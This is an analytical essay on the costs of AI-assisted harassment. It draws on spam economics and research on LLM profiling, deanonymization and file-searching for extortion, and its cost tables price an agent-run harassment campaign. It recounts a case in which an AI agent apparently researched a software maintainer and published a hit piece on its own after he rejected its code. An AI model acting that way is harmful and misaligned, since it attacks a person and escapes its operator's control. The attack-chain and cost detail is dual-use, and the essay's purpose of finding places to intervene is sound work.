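# The economics of cheap automated harassment and where to intervene

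## What counts as automated harassment, and who carries it out?

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected a code change it had submitted. According to Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the agent searched his past work and personal details for material, and its post accused him of prejudice and insecurity.

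An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a browser, email or code to carry out multi-step tasks. Automated harassment is repeated hostile contact or publication aimed at a person, in which software does most of the researching, writing or sending. A reputation attack is the publication of false or damaging claims meant to change what others think of a person or business. The two overlap, but either can occur alone. Machine-written threats sent repeatedly to a private inbox don't affect the victim's public reputation, and a single false article about a restaurant isn't repeated contact with anyone. The post about Shambaugh easily fits the definition of a reputation attack, but the case is a weaker example of harassment because the agent wrote only a couple of hostile posts.

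Online abuse was common well before agents. In *SoK*, a survey of research on online hate and harassment, Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues questioned 50,000 people in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018. About 48% had experienced online abuse, and 25% had experienced a severe form, such as stalking or physical threats. Only 5% reported sustained harassment or bullying, the figure closest to the definition above. Many of the milder experiences were brief and isolated. Keeping up a campaign by hand takes time, and most people who insult a stranger online do not spend weeks at it.

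### What separates it from spam, fraud and influence campaigns

The attacker's aim distinguishes these abuses better than the tools do, because they all use similar tools, including fake accounts and bulk messages. A spammer wants a sale and a fraudster wants a payment, and neither much cares who provides it. A political influence campaign is meant to shift the opinions of a large public. A harasser wants a particular person to suffer or to give way. Thomas and colleagues base their definition on the attacker's intent to harm the target emotionally or control the target by coercion, whatever other effects the attack has.

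Findings about spam apply only partly to harassment, and they apply best when the attacker is running a business. A spammer loses almost nothing when one recipient blocks a message, and abandons a campaign that stops making money. A man harassing a former partner will not switch to another victim, and he does not expect to make money from the harassment.

Some cases combine political falsehood with harassment. Believers in Pizzagate, the false conspiracy theory that Hillary Clinton ran a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria, went on to harass the restaurant's staff. Harassment and influence campaigns also differ in what counts as success. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) notes that whether foreign influence campaigns sway public opinion, even with AI, remains an open question. Harassment can succeed more easily because it only has to frighten one person into silence.

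Sorting harassment by aim is difficult in practice because software has trouble detecting aims. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (2025) describes a mismatch between platform rules, which often depend on what an author intended, and abuse-detection models, which typically do not capture intent. For example, a hundred angry messages to a company may come from a hundred real customers or from one rival using a script.

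### Five kinds of attacker

A lone person with a grudge usually has one victim in mind and more time than money. KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026) describes a man who, prosecutors said, called his victim about 600 times in one week with threatening messages. That is about one call every eleven minutes of every waking day, which gives a rough idea of the most one person can do by hand. A case is not automated harassment just because AI was used somewhere in it. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* reports that a Florida man used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he took a plea deal on charges that included threats and cyberstalking. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT wrote or sent the abuse.

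Paid services attack whomever their customers name. They include booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks (floods of unwanted traffic that knock a victim offline), and sellers of smears. For *The Price of Influence*, analysts at the security company Recorded Future invented a business and paid a seller on a Russian-speaking criminal forum $4,200 to ruin its reputation. The seller's price list offered a short article for $15, a social media post for $8, and promotion in search results for $1,500. The seller claimed to have a team of journalists, editors, translators, search specialists and hackers. Much of such a team's work is writing and translation, which language models now do for very little money.

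The extortionist harms victims to get money from them. In *Libel Inc*, Bhalerao and McCoy studied nine websites that publish anonymous, unverified accusations against named people, mostly about infidelity. Nearly all the sites carried advertisements for "reputation management" firms that promised to get posts taken down. Posing as a victim, the researchers asked six of these firms for quotes, and five gave prices between $2,000 and $5,800. The firms guaranteed removals that an ordinary lawyer could not, so Bhalerao and McCoy inferred at least an informal agreement between the sites and the firms, though they did not prove shared ownership. The posts often come from individuals with a grudge, so the writer of an attack can be acting from spite while the publisher is acting for profit.

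An organised or state group can divide the work among many people. Some groups are loose crowds. *Understanding the Phases and Themes of Coordinated Online Aggression Attacks* describes communities such as 4chan's Politically Incorrect board, where members use a discussion on one site to launch attacks on users of another, such as YouTube. Other groups have offices and budgets. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used invented journalists and a think tank to spread geopolitical messages. Both were influence campaigns, but a group that already has invented journalists and a supply of accounts can use them against a single critic at little extra expense.

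The last category is the agent that attacks without being told to. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun later wrote to Shambaugh and denied ordering the post or reading it before it went up. In a follow-up post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the behaviour plausible for this kind of agent, but pointed out that an operator in full control could also easily prompt one to do it. If the operator did order the post, the case belongs with the lone person with a grudge. The difference matters for prevention because the threat of punishment can deter a person who plans an attack, but not a careless operator who is unaware of it.

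How attacks divide among these five is unknown. Matias (2026), a researcher of online communities, asked on social media as late as November 2026 whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker has seven tasks and relies on a company's service for nearly all of them. The table includes two kinds of AI supply. An API provider sells access to a model that runs on its own servers, and can cut a customer off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't cut users off.

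| Stage | What the attacker does | Companies involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a victim | Settles on a person or business, or finds the person behind an anonymous account | Social networks and forums, such as LinkedIn and Reddit |
| Gathering information | Collects addresses, relatives, employers and old posts | Search engines such as Google and Bing; people-search sites; data brokers; API providers |
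| Writing | Produces messages, articles, images or false complaints | API providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; makers and distributors of open-weight models |
| Obtaining accounts | Registers, buys or takes over identities to send from | Email providers, phone companies, social networks |
| Delivery | Reaches the victim, or the people whose opinion the victim depends on | Social networks, email and phone companies, web hosts, search engines |
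| Keeping it up | Replaces blocked accounts and keeps pages online | Web hosts, domain registrars, social networks, payment companies |
| Avoiding consequences | Stays unidentified, or out of reach of the law | Internet providers, API providers, banks and others that hold records |

The order of these steps can vary. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, describe a similar chain of ten phases, meant to cover scams, harassment and espionage. They put acquiring accounts and internet addresses first, because an attacker probably needs these even to look up a target on social media. They also note that not every operation goes through every phase. A person with a grudge doesn't need to choose a victim, and may send everything from a personal phone.

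Other attackers have to work to choose a victim, and pseudonyms used to make that harder. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) tested whether language models could match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same person, such as users of the forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn pages. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, the method found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older technique found almost none.

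*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested the next stage, research on a victim. An agent answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' family, relationships and location as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read the dossiers on themselves rated them highly accurate, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to compile one. This is strong evidence about the research stage, but not about whether later stages have become easier. The agent sometimes found home addresses, which harassers tend to publish. An earlier study that Thomas and colleagues cite examined more than 4,500 cases of "doxing", the exposure of someone's personal details to a wide audience, and found a physical address in 90% of them.

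Accounts are a running expense because platforms keep closing them. A seller told Recorded Future that a campaign usually began with a few thousand new accounts, since only a fraction would survive.

Attackers can send their messages to the victim, to an audience, or to an authority they hope to fool. Thomas and colleagues classify the last of these as false reporting. It includes "swatting", in which a hoax report of a violent crime sends armed police to the victim's home. The FBI counted roughly 400 cases of swatting in 2013. Recorded Future's seller made a similar offer, to tell the police that the invented company was involved in human trafficking. Attacks of this sort never pass through a platform's spam filter.

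Published accusations need little upkeep. Bhalerao and McCoy tracked 2,312 posts on the nine sites they studied for four weeks, and two disappeared. The headline of a removed post often stayed in the site's menus, where search engines could still find it.

Someone whose agent does the visible work may find it easy to avoid consequences. MJ Rathbun's operator has stayed anonymous, and used models from several suppliers so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing an agent to its owner by having an authority plant a marker, called a canary, in material the agent will come across. The paper lists sustained harassment of a former partner among the uses to guard against.

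### Five economic terms

Marginal cost is the cost of one more message, attack or victim once the attacker has paid for the set-up. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a system that compiles a full profile of a person from the web. Building it took skilled work, but running it on one more person cost under $3 in fees for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The system needed web access, because a model working from memory alone found, on average, only about three web addresses and facts.

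An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it. Spam is the standard example. *The Economics of Spam* (Reiley and Rao, 2012) estimated that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers pay none of that, so this cost gives them no reason to send less.

The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty if caught. The caller in the KIRO 7 case got 80 months in prison. If courts convicted one such caller in ten, the expected penalty would be eight months; at one in a hundred, it would be about 24 days. An attacker who weighs things up at all compares the value of a successful attack with the sum of the marginal cost and the expected penalty. Once software has cut the marginal cost to a few dollars, the expected penalty makes up most of that sum, and it depends heavily on whether anyone can trace the attack.

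A choke point is a service that many attackers depend on and few companies supply. Banks may be one for extortion, since all five of the removal firms that gave Bhalerao and McCoy a price asked for a bank transfer or offered one as an option. Thomas and colleagues doubt that harassment in general has a choke point. They argue that defenders against cybercrime can cut off its income, which leaves the fake accounts and spam that served it without a purpose, but that harassment has no such "dependency chain". Nimmo and Hutchins are more hopeful, and hold that breaking any one link disrupts at least part of an operation. The two positions are fairly close, because a link in the chain need not be a choke point. Every attacker needs an account or a phone line, for example, but many companies supply those. The income of a paid service or an extortionist is a more promising target, though a lone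 person with a grudge earns nothing from the attack. API providers might become a choke point for agents, to the extent that open-weight models are a poor substitute.

Displacement occurs when attackers respond to an intervention by moving to another supplier, method or victim instead of stopping. Google removed the home page of one of the libel sites from its search results, but a copy of the site at a slightly different web address remained in the results.

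## What did researchers learn from the economics of spam?

Spam has unusually good cost figures because computer scientists infiltrated the networks that sent it. The figures show how cheap a message has to be before it pays to send it to nearly everyone, and how thin a spammer's profit could be.

### How many emails it took to make a sale

Storm was a botnet, a network of infected computers that a distant operator controlled without their owners' knowledge. A few master servers issued orders, proxy machines passed them along, and worker machines sent the emails. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues ran eight of the proxy machines. As orders passed through, they replaced the links in the outgoing spam with links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. This let them count how many recipients clicked and how many tried to buy, without adding to the spam Storm was already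 sending.

The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the part of Storm that the team could see tried to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them, or 23.8%. The site received 10,522 visits, excluding those by automated crawlers, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. To avoid collecting card details, the researchers made their copy of the site show an error message at the checkout, and they counted each attempt as a sale. The 28 orders would have totaled $2,731.88, and all but one were for "male-enhancement" products.

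The conversion rate is the share of messages that produce the result the sender wants. For Storm's pharmacy it was one sale per 12.4 million emails sent, or one per 3.0 million delivered. A delivered email is one that the recipient's mail server accepted, though the server may then have put it in a junk folder. To measure how many reached an inbox, the team added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. At Gmail about one pharmacy email in 15,000 reached the inbox, and at Hotmail none did. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 of the emails would have reached an inbox, and nearly half of those would have had to produce a visit to the site to account for the visits recorded. Most of the visitors therefore probably used mail services with weaker filters. The team found many small domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

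Kanich and colleagues call their result a single data point and warn against using it to justify assumptions in other settings. They also recorded only 28 sales, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about one in 9 million and one in 19 million emails sent.

### When a campaign pays

A spam campaign makes money when

profit per sale × conversion rate > cost per message.

Reiley and Rao use a profit of $50 per sale and a cost of $30 per million delivered emails, so a spammer needs one sale per 1.7 million delivered to break even. If mail servers reject four in five emails, that is one sale per 8.3 million sent. Storm's pharmacy campaign fell short of both rates, with one sale per 3.0 million delivered and 12.4 million sent. At these prices it would have cost about $2,480 and earned $1,400.

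The market price for sending spam was a little under $80 per million emails, or more than $25,000 for Storm's whole pharmacy campaign. Kanich and colleagues calculated that hiring someone else to send the emails would have made sense only at a twentieth of that price, or about $4 per million. Storm's operators kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. The team suggests that the operators were selling the drugs themselves and using their own botnet, so they never paid the market price for delivery.

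Botnets may have been available for less than that. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues obtained a copy of a private forum for spammers in 2010, which they describe in *The Underground Economy of Spam*. Sellers there rented out botnets that could send 100 million emails a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3.30 per million if the customer used the full capacity. Reiley and Rao give the capacity as 10 million a day, which would make each email cost ten times as much. At $3.30 per million, a spammer breaks even with one sale per 15 million emails sent, and Storm's measured rate was slightly better than that. But the measured rate is based on only 28 sales, too few to be sure whether the campaign would have made a profit at that price.

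The table applies the rule to several prices, with a profit of $50 per sale throughout.

| Method | Price | Rate needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postal advertising (Kanich and colleagues) | $250 to $1,000 per thousand sent | One sale per 50 to 200 sent |
| Spam bought by the message (Stone-Gross and colleagues) | $100 to $500 per million sent | One sale per 100,000 to 500,000 sent |
| Spam from a rented botnet (Reiley and Rao) | $30 per million delivered | One sale per 1.7 million delivered, or 8.3 million sent |
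| Spam from a rented botnet, at the forum's price (Stone-Gross and colleagues) | $3.30 per million sent | One sale per 15 million sent |

A firm that advertises by post has to choose its recipients with some care because at least one in 200 must buy, but a spammer who needs one buyer in 15 million has no reason to leave anyone out. Storm's operators did not even remove duplicates, so nearly four in ten of the pharmacy emails went to an address already on the list.

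Filters affect the rule by raising the cost of each delivered email. If a better filter cuts the share of emails delivered from 24% to 2.4%, each delivered email costs the spammer ten times as much. A campaign that was only just profitable then loses money, even though sending each email costs the same as before. Kanich and colleagues concluded from this that Storm's profit margins may have been thin enough for new defences to make its spam unprofitable.

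### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar earned

The externality ratio is the harm an activity imposes on others divided by the gain to the person who causes it. Reiley and Rao estimate the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at about $200 million a year and the cost of spam at almost $20 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. In the version of their paper on SSRN, a repository for working papers, they calculate that this is three times the ratio for car theft and at least 100 times the ratio for pollution from cars.

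Most of the estimated cost of spam is the time people spend dealing with it. The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed Reiley and Rao's paper at a conference, sets out its assumptions in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). Reiley and Rao assume that a person needs five seconds to deal with a spam email that gets past the filter, and that an hour of that person's time is worth $25. Each such email therefore costs about 3.5 cents, and the yearly total is $14 billion. Filters, servers and other technology add about $6.5 billion.

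Gans asked around and concluded that one second was more accurate, which cuts the cost in time to $2.8 billion. He also put spammers' income at about $300 million. The next table shows how much the ratio depends on these estimates.

| Assumptions | Yearly cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five seconds, $25 an hour, $200 million in revenue | $20.5 billion | About 100 to 1 |
| Same, but $12.50 an hour | $13.5 billion | About 68 to 1 |
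| Same, but one second | $9.3 billion | About 47 to 1 |
| One second and $300 million in revenue | $9.3 billion | 31 to 1 |
| No cost for time at all, $200 million in revenue | $6.5 billion | About 33 to 1 |

The technology figure is also shaky. Gans notes that it roughly equals the annual revenue of one security company, Symantec, and that some of what businesses pay security companies is profit for those companies rather than a loss to society.

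Other corrections could raise the ratio. The journal abstract describes the $20 billion as a cost to Americans, while the body of the article, as Reiley and Rao published it, treats it as a worldwide total. If the abstract is right, the ratio understates the harm because it compares American harm with worldwide revenue. The $200 million is also revenue, not profit. Spammers have expenses, so the harm per dollar of profit must be larger.

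A more basic objection is that some people want spam. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that there is a "non-trivial demand" for it, and treat ordinary commercial spam as a form of advertising. The ratio leaves out what buyers gain from their purchases. But even if that gain equaled what they paid, total benefits would only double, and the ratio would fall from 100 to 50. The figure of 100 is best read as a rough midpoint, but under all these assumptions spam does tens of dollars of harm for every dollar it earns.

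Reiley and Rao estimate that without filters, users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion. They do not take the number literally, because people would give up on email first. Gans regards the billions spent on spam as the price of an open system in which strangers can write to anyone, and wonders whether it is worth paying.

### How filters changed the industry

Early spammers mostly worked alone and ran their own online shops. Mail providers then began sharing blacklists of the internet addresses that sent spam. Spammers responded by sending through other people's infected computers, and Kanich and colleagues credit the blacklists with the rise of large botnets. When filters began to recognise the wording of spam, spammers wrote software that varied each message slightly, and they sent more messages to make up for those the filters caught.

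Few people could do all of this alone, so they divided the work. By the time Reiley and Rao were writing, merchants supplied the goods, botnet operators delivered the emails, and spammers had become something like advertising agents. SpamIt, a programme that sold prescription drugs, paid a 40% commission to whoever brought in the customer.

Groups of spammers rented the Cutwail botnet to deliver their email, using a web page in Russian or English that came with an instruction manual and a support team. Stone-Gross and colleagues gained access to 16 of its servers in August 2010, after hosting companies shut the servers down. The servers' records showed 1.7 trillion attempted emails since June 2009, and mail servers had accepted about 30% of them. More than half of the failures were due to nonexistent addresses, and about 17% were due to blacklists.

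Blacklists cost the operators more than that share suggests, because they had to keep replacing infected computers. About 46% of Cutwail's computers were on at least one blacklist within three hours of coming online, and 90% within about 18 hours. Forum members complained of botnets losing half their computers in a day. A thousand replacements cost about $13 in Asia and $125 in the United States. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that Cutwail's operators might have spent $1,500 to $15,000 on a recurring basis to maintain the botnet's size, and that they made $1.7 million to $4.2 million from June 2009 onwards. Spam therefore remained profitable despite the filters, but only for people with the skill to keep rebuilding their botnets.

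The specialists made spamming easier for everyone else. A customer of Cutwail needed money and something to send, but did not need to know how to infect a computer. Defences that drive out amateurs can therefore create a market in which amateurs hire professionals. Booters and the smear sellers that Recorded Future contacted sell harassment in much the same way.

Spam filters improve as they see more mail, because when many users mark a message as spam, the provider can block it for everyone else. Reiley and Rao think this advantage of size helped a few large companies take over email. Spammers also attacked the voting system. Reiley and Rao report that over four months in 2009, 63% of the "not spam" votes at Yahoo came from accounts that had never marked anything as spam. Yahoo was also fighting fake accounts. In 2011 it received about 2.5 million new sign-ups a day, closed a quarter of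 them at once, and closed another quarter within a week for suspicious sending.

### What has happened to email spam since 2012

According to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013), spam made up 80% to 90% of all email for several years before its share began to fall in 2012. The security company Kaspersky (2026) puts the share for 2025 at 44.99%. Companies measure spam in different ways, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A smaller share need not mean fewer spam messages, because the share also falls when people send more ordinary email.

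Criminal email has shown no matching decline. Kaspersky counted over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before. The industry group APWG tracks phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or card details. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* gives 3.8 million attacks for 2025, compared with 3.76 million for 2024. APWG also recorded 45% fewer spam campaigns in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before, but this is poor evidence of a decline because email systems had started blocking users from forwarding suspicious messages to the group.

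Meanwhile fraud has grown. Muncaster (2026), in *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing*, reports that the number of online scams detected by the internet company Akamai doubled between July 2025 and June 2026, and passed six million in the second quarter of 2026. Spammers began moving away from selling goods much earlier. Of the Cutwail operations that Stone-Gross and colleagues could classify in 2010, 16 were phishing and only two sold drugs.

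The break-even rule may help explain the change. If both succeed equally often, a fraud that takes $5,000 from each victim can spend 100 times as much per message as a pharmacy that makes $50 a sale. The fraudster can use the extra money to make messages more convincing. In a test of email filters in the third quarter of 2026, Răileanu and Luca (2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*) found phishing emails hard to block because they imitated familiar invoices, bank notices and subscription renewals, and the danger appeared only after the reader followed a link.

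### What does not carry over to harassment

Most harassers aren't selling anything, so the break-even rule works only for those who do it for money. If one victim in 100 pays $2,000 to have an accusation taken down, each accusation an extortionist publishes is worth $20 on average. A person with a grudge has no profit to put into the formula and no income to lose if banks refuse to handle payments, as some did with spammers.

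A harasser's message also succeeds far more easily than a spammer's. In the Storm experiment, the conversion rate rose steeply as the sender asked for less. It took 12.4 million emails to get one person to try to buy something, about 265,000 to get one person to run a free program disguised as an electronic postcard, and about 33,000 to get one visit to the pharmacy site. A threat only has to be read, and one reading may be enough. A filter that stops 99% of messages would ruin a spammer who is close to breaking even, but it would still let through six of a harasser's 600 threats. A reputation attack can work similarly, since a false accusation does its damage if a single employer finds it.

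Spam spreads its harm thinly over very many people, at 3.5 cents or less per email, while harassment concentrates harm on one person or a few. Multiplying the seconds spent reading a threat by an hourly wage would miss nearly all of the damage, so researchers can't use the spam calculation to work out an externality ratio for harassment. Concentrated harm probably also weakens the commercial case for prevention, because every customer of an email provider notices when spam gets through, but only a small share suffer sustained harassment at any one time.

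Spam filters also depend on repetition. Thousands of people receive nearly the same email, and the first to report it protect the rest. When an attacker writes each message for one victim, only that victim can report it, usually after reading it.

The cost of sending messages was never much of an obstacle to harassment. At the highest price on the spammers' forum, $500 per million, 600 emails would have cost 30 cents in 2010. The man in the KIRO 7 case spent a week of his own time making that many calls. People like him were limited instead by the labour of finding out about a victim and writing or speaking each message, the trouble of getting new accounts, and the risk of prison.

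## Which costs of an attack have fallen, and which have not?

Language models have made the research and writing in a harassment campaign very cheap. They have had much less effect on the price of accounts, and the risk of prison depends more on police and courts than on software. A rough estimate for a single campaign shows how large each cost now is.

### A month-long campaign, by hand and with an agent

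Suppose an attacker sends one person 150 hostile messages over a month, using 20 accounts because platforms keep closing them. By hand, this might take ten hours: three to research the victim, four to write the messages, and one each to open accounts, send the messages and keep the campaign going. At $25 an hour, the rate Reiley and Rao used, the work costs $250, though a person with a grudge may not count those hours as an expense.

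AI suppliers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. They charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). GPT-6 Luna, a cheap hosted model from OpenAI, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, costs $0.15 and $0.60 on DeepSeek's own service, and twice that in busy hours, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026).

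Tests of similar tasks give an idea of how many tokens a campaign would need. The system in *Profiling for Pennies* spent under $3 per profile on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an experiment in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), a preview version of the same model read 334,000 tokens and wrote 65,000 for a little less than $2. At that rate, a profile takes perhaps 500,000 tokens of input and 100,000 of output, which would cost ten cents on Luna. If the model reads 5,000 tokens of background for each message and writes 1,000, including its reasoning, all 150 messages would cost 15 cents.

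Using websites takes far more tokens, because the agent has to reread a page's code whenever the page changes. Carlini and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet make a transfer on a bank's website. This took 11 clicks and seven typed entries, and used about a million input tokens, at a cost of $3. The table assumes a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per visit. The input figure is a high estimate, because posting a message is simpler than making a transfer. The table covers 200 visits: 150 to send messages, 20 to open accounts and 30 for daily checks.

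Two items in the table do not depend on the model. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of phone verification for a new US account at $0.26. The range in the table allows for failed attempts. The last row is based on a one-in-1,000 chance of conviction and the 80-month sentence in the KIRO 7 case, valued at $4,000 a month in lost pay, or $320,000.

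| Item | By hand | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | $75 (3 hours) | $0.10 | $0.14 |
| Writing | $100 (4 hours) | $0.15 | $0.20 |
| Opening accounts | $25 (1 hour) | $2 | $3 |
| Delivery | $25 (1 hour) | $16 | $23 |
| Upkeep | $25 (1 hour) | $3 | $5 |
| Human set-up and supervision | None | $25 (1 hour) | $25 (1 hour) |
| Phone verification for 20 accounts | $6 to $25 | $6 to $25 | $6 to $25 |
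| Total before any penalty | About $255 to $275 | About $50 to $70 | About $60 to $80 |
| Expected penalty | $320 | $320 | $320 |

Research and writing take seven of the ten hours needed for an attack by hand, and with Luna they cost 25 cents. The total cost, excluding the penalty, falls by about three-quarters. Reusing the same set-up on a second victim removes the hour of human work, so the marginal cost with Luna is about $27 to $46.

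The estimated token costs could be too high or too low. Suppliers charge much less for text that a model has recently read, which they keep in a cache. Coding agents get 90% or more of their input from the cache (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). If an agent visiting websites also reached 90%, it would cost about $5 for the month on either model. But an agent that kept failing and needed ten times as many tokens could cost over $200 on Luna, nearly as much as a person. The figure for human work is also rough. Volunteers in the study by Paleka, Lermen and colleagues estimated that research by hand would take 30 hours, which would cost $750 instead of $75.

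### Searching private files for something damaging

That cost covers only research on public information. Carlini and colleagues studied a more invasive kind, in which a criminal has already broken into someone's computer and wants to make money from its contents. The usual method is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals treat every victim the same way because, until recently, a person would have had to read each victim's files to find out what that victim would pay most to protect.

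In a simple model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Criminals could afford to study one rich target closely or to attack millions of people crudely, but not both. An AI model that reads files cheaply would raise the profit per victim without reducing the number of victims.

The team tested whether models could find damaging material in several collections of files. The main one was half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

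| Material | What the models found | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enron emails, searched for passwords | Over 600 passwords, about twice as many as older software found | $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the older software |
| Enron emails, searched for compromising relationships | An employee's affair with a colleague | Several thousand dollars |
| 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings | Three conversations that clearly incriminated the company | Up to $15 |
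| One million images from the web | 12 images with sensitive financial information | About $10,000 |

Searching emails for relationships is more relevant to blackmail than searching for passwords, which older software can already do. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of one employee's emails at a time and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It inferred that one woman was probably an employee's wife, because they discussed groceries, and that he was secretly meeting another woman. It could do this even if no single email mentioned an affair. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this reliably. Finding one affair cost several thousand dollars, so a blackmailer would have needed a large payment to break even.

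Searching strangers' files at random is wasteful. Among the web images, each useful one cost more than $800 to find. Searching the files of a chosen person is much more productive. From 540 photos on one researcher's phone, two models extracted relatives' names, birth dates and addresses, as well as medical information from a scanned invoice. A harasser who already has access to a former partner's phone or email could run a similar search without breaking into anything.

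The Enron result may slightly overstate the models' ability. The emails have been public for over twenty years, so they, or discussions of them, may have been in the models' training data. The team also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the number of passwords, because people are less likely to email passwords now.

Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals could use such discoveries to tailor their demands, but they did not test this. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which open-weight models examined a computer, picked out sensitive files and wrote an extortion note that referred to them, without a human operator. The study did not examine how an attacker would get into the computer or whether a victim would pay. It is good evidence that software can produce a tailored threat, but it does not show whether a tailored threat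 earns more than a standard one.

Raz and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly because commercial suppliers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the customer. Luna's supplier could do the same to someone who used it for plainly abusive work. The DeepSeek column would then give the more realistic cost, which is only about $10 higher.

### How far model prices have fallen

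In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues thought their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. They expected that to change, because the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 "over the past three years". Their source, the research group Epoch AI, gives that range as the fall per year. Even a ninefold fall each year would make the same performance about 700 times cheaper after three years, rather than 9 times.

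Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched them. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a model costing $0.12 per million tokens beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, so the price of that performance had fallen about 300-fold in 21 months. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI is less confident that they will continue.

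Estimates from other researchers vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study which found that the cost of getting a correct answer to a mathematics problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and about threefold on another. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that the price of the cheapest class of models halves every 1.1 years. That rate is much slower than Epoch AI's range because Du tracks the price of a class of product, and the models in that class keep improving. Epoch AI's approach is better for estimating an attacker's costs, because an attacker who needs a model just good enough to write a threat gains nothing from one that can also do advanced mathematics.

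The next table shows the model's share of the same campaign's cost, without caching, at several dates. The 2026 prices for OpenAI's models and the April price for DeepSeek come from Woolf.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | $3 for input | Over $600 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 | $0.14 / $0.28 | $29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, June 2026 | $1 / $6 | $215 |
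| GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 30, 2026 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $43 |
| GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak, September 2026 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $32 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent would have cost more than twice as much as ten hours of human work. Luna became about ten times cheaper in three months, though an attacker willing to use an open-weight model could already have paid a low price in April. DeepSeek's output price rose over the same period, and TechNode (2026) reports that the company now doubles its rates at peak hours. At a thirtieth of the price, an Enron search that cost $3,000 would now cost $100, or less than a dollar per employee, if the cheaper model could spot an affair as reliably.

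The average price per token also fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Part of that drop may be due to customers switching to cheaper models, so individual models did not necessarily become 83% cheaper.

Some of the discount may not last. Token prices fell in 2026, but the cost of renting the chips that run AI models rose (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Phillips attributes the falling prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and doubts that AI companies will make sustained profits soon. OpenAI credits more efficient technology, which would make the cuts easier to sustain. Even if Luna went back to its June price, it would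 cost slightly less than the $250 of human work. Someone who runs a downloaded model is safe from a supplier's price rises but has to pay for the chips.

### Why accounts still cost money

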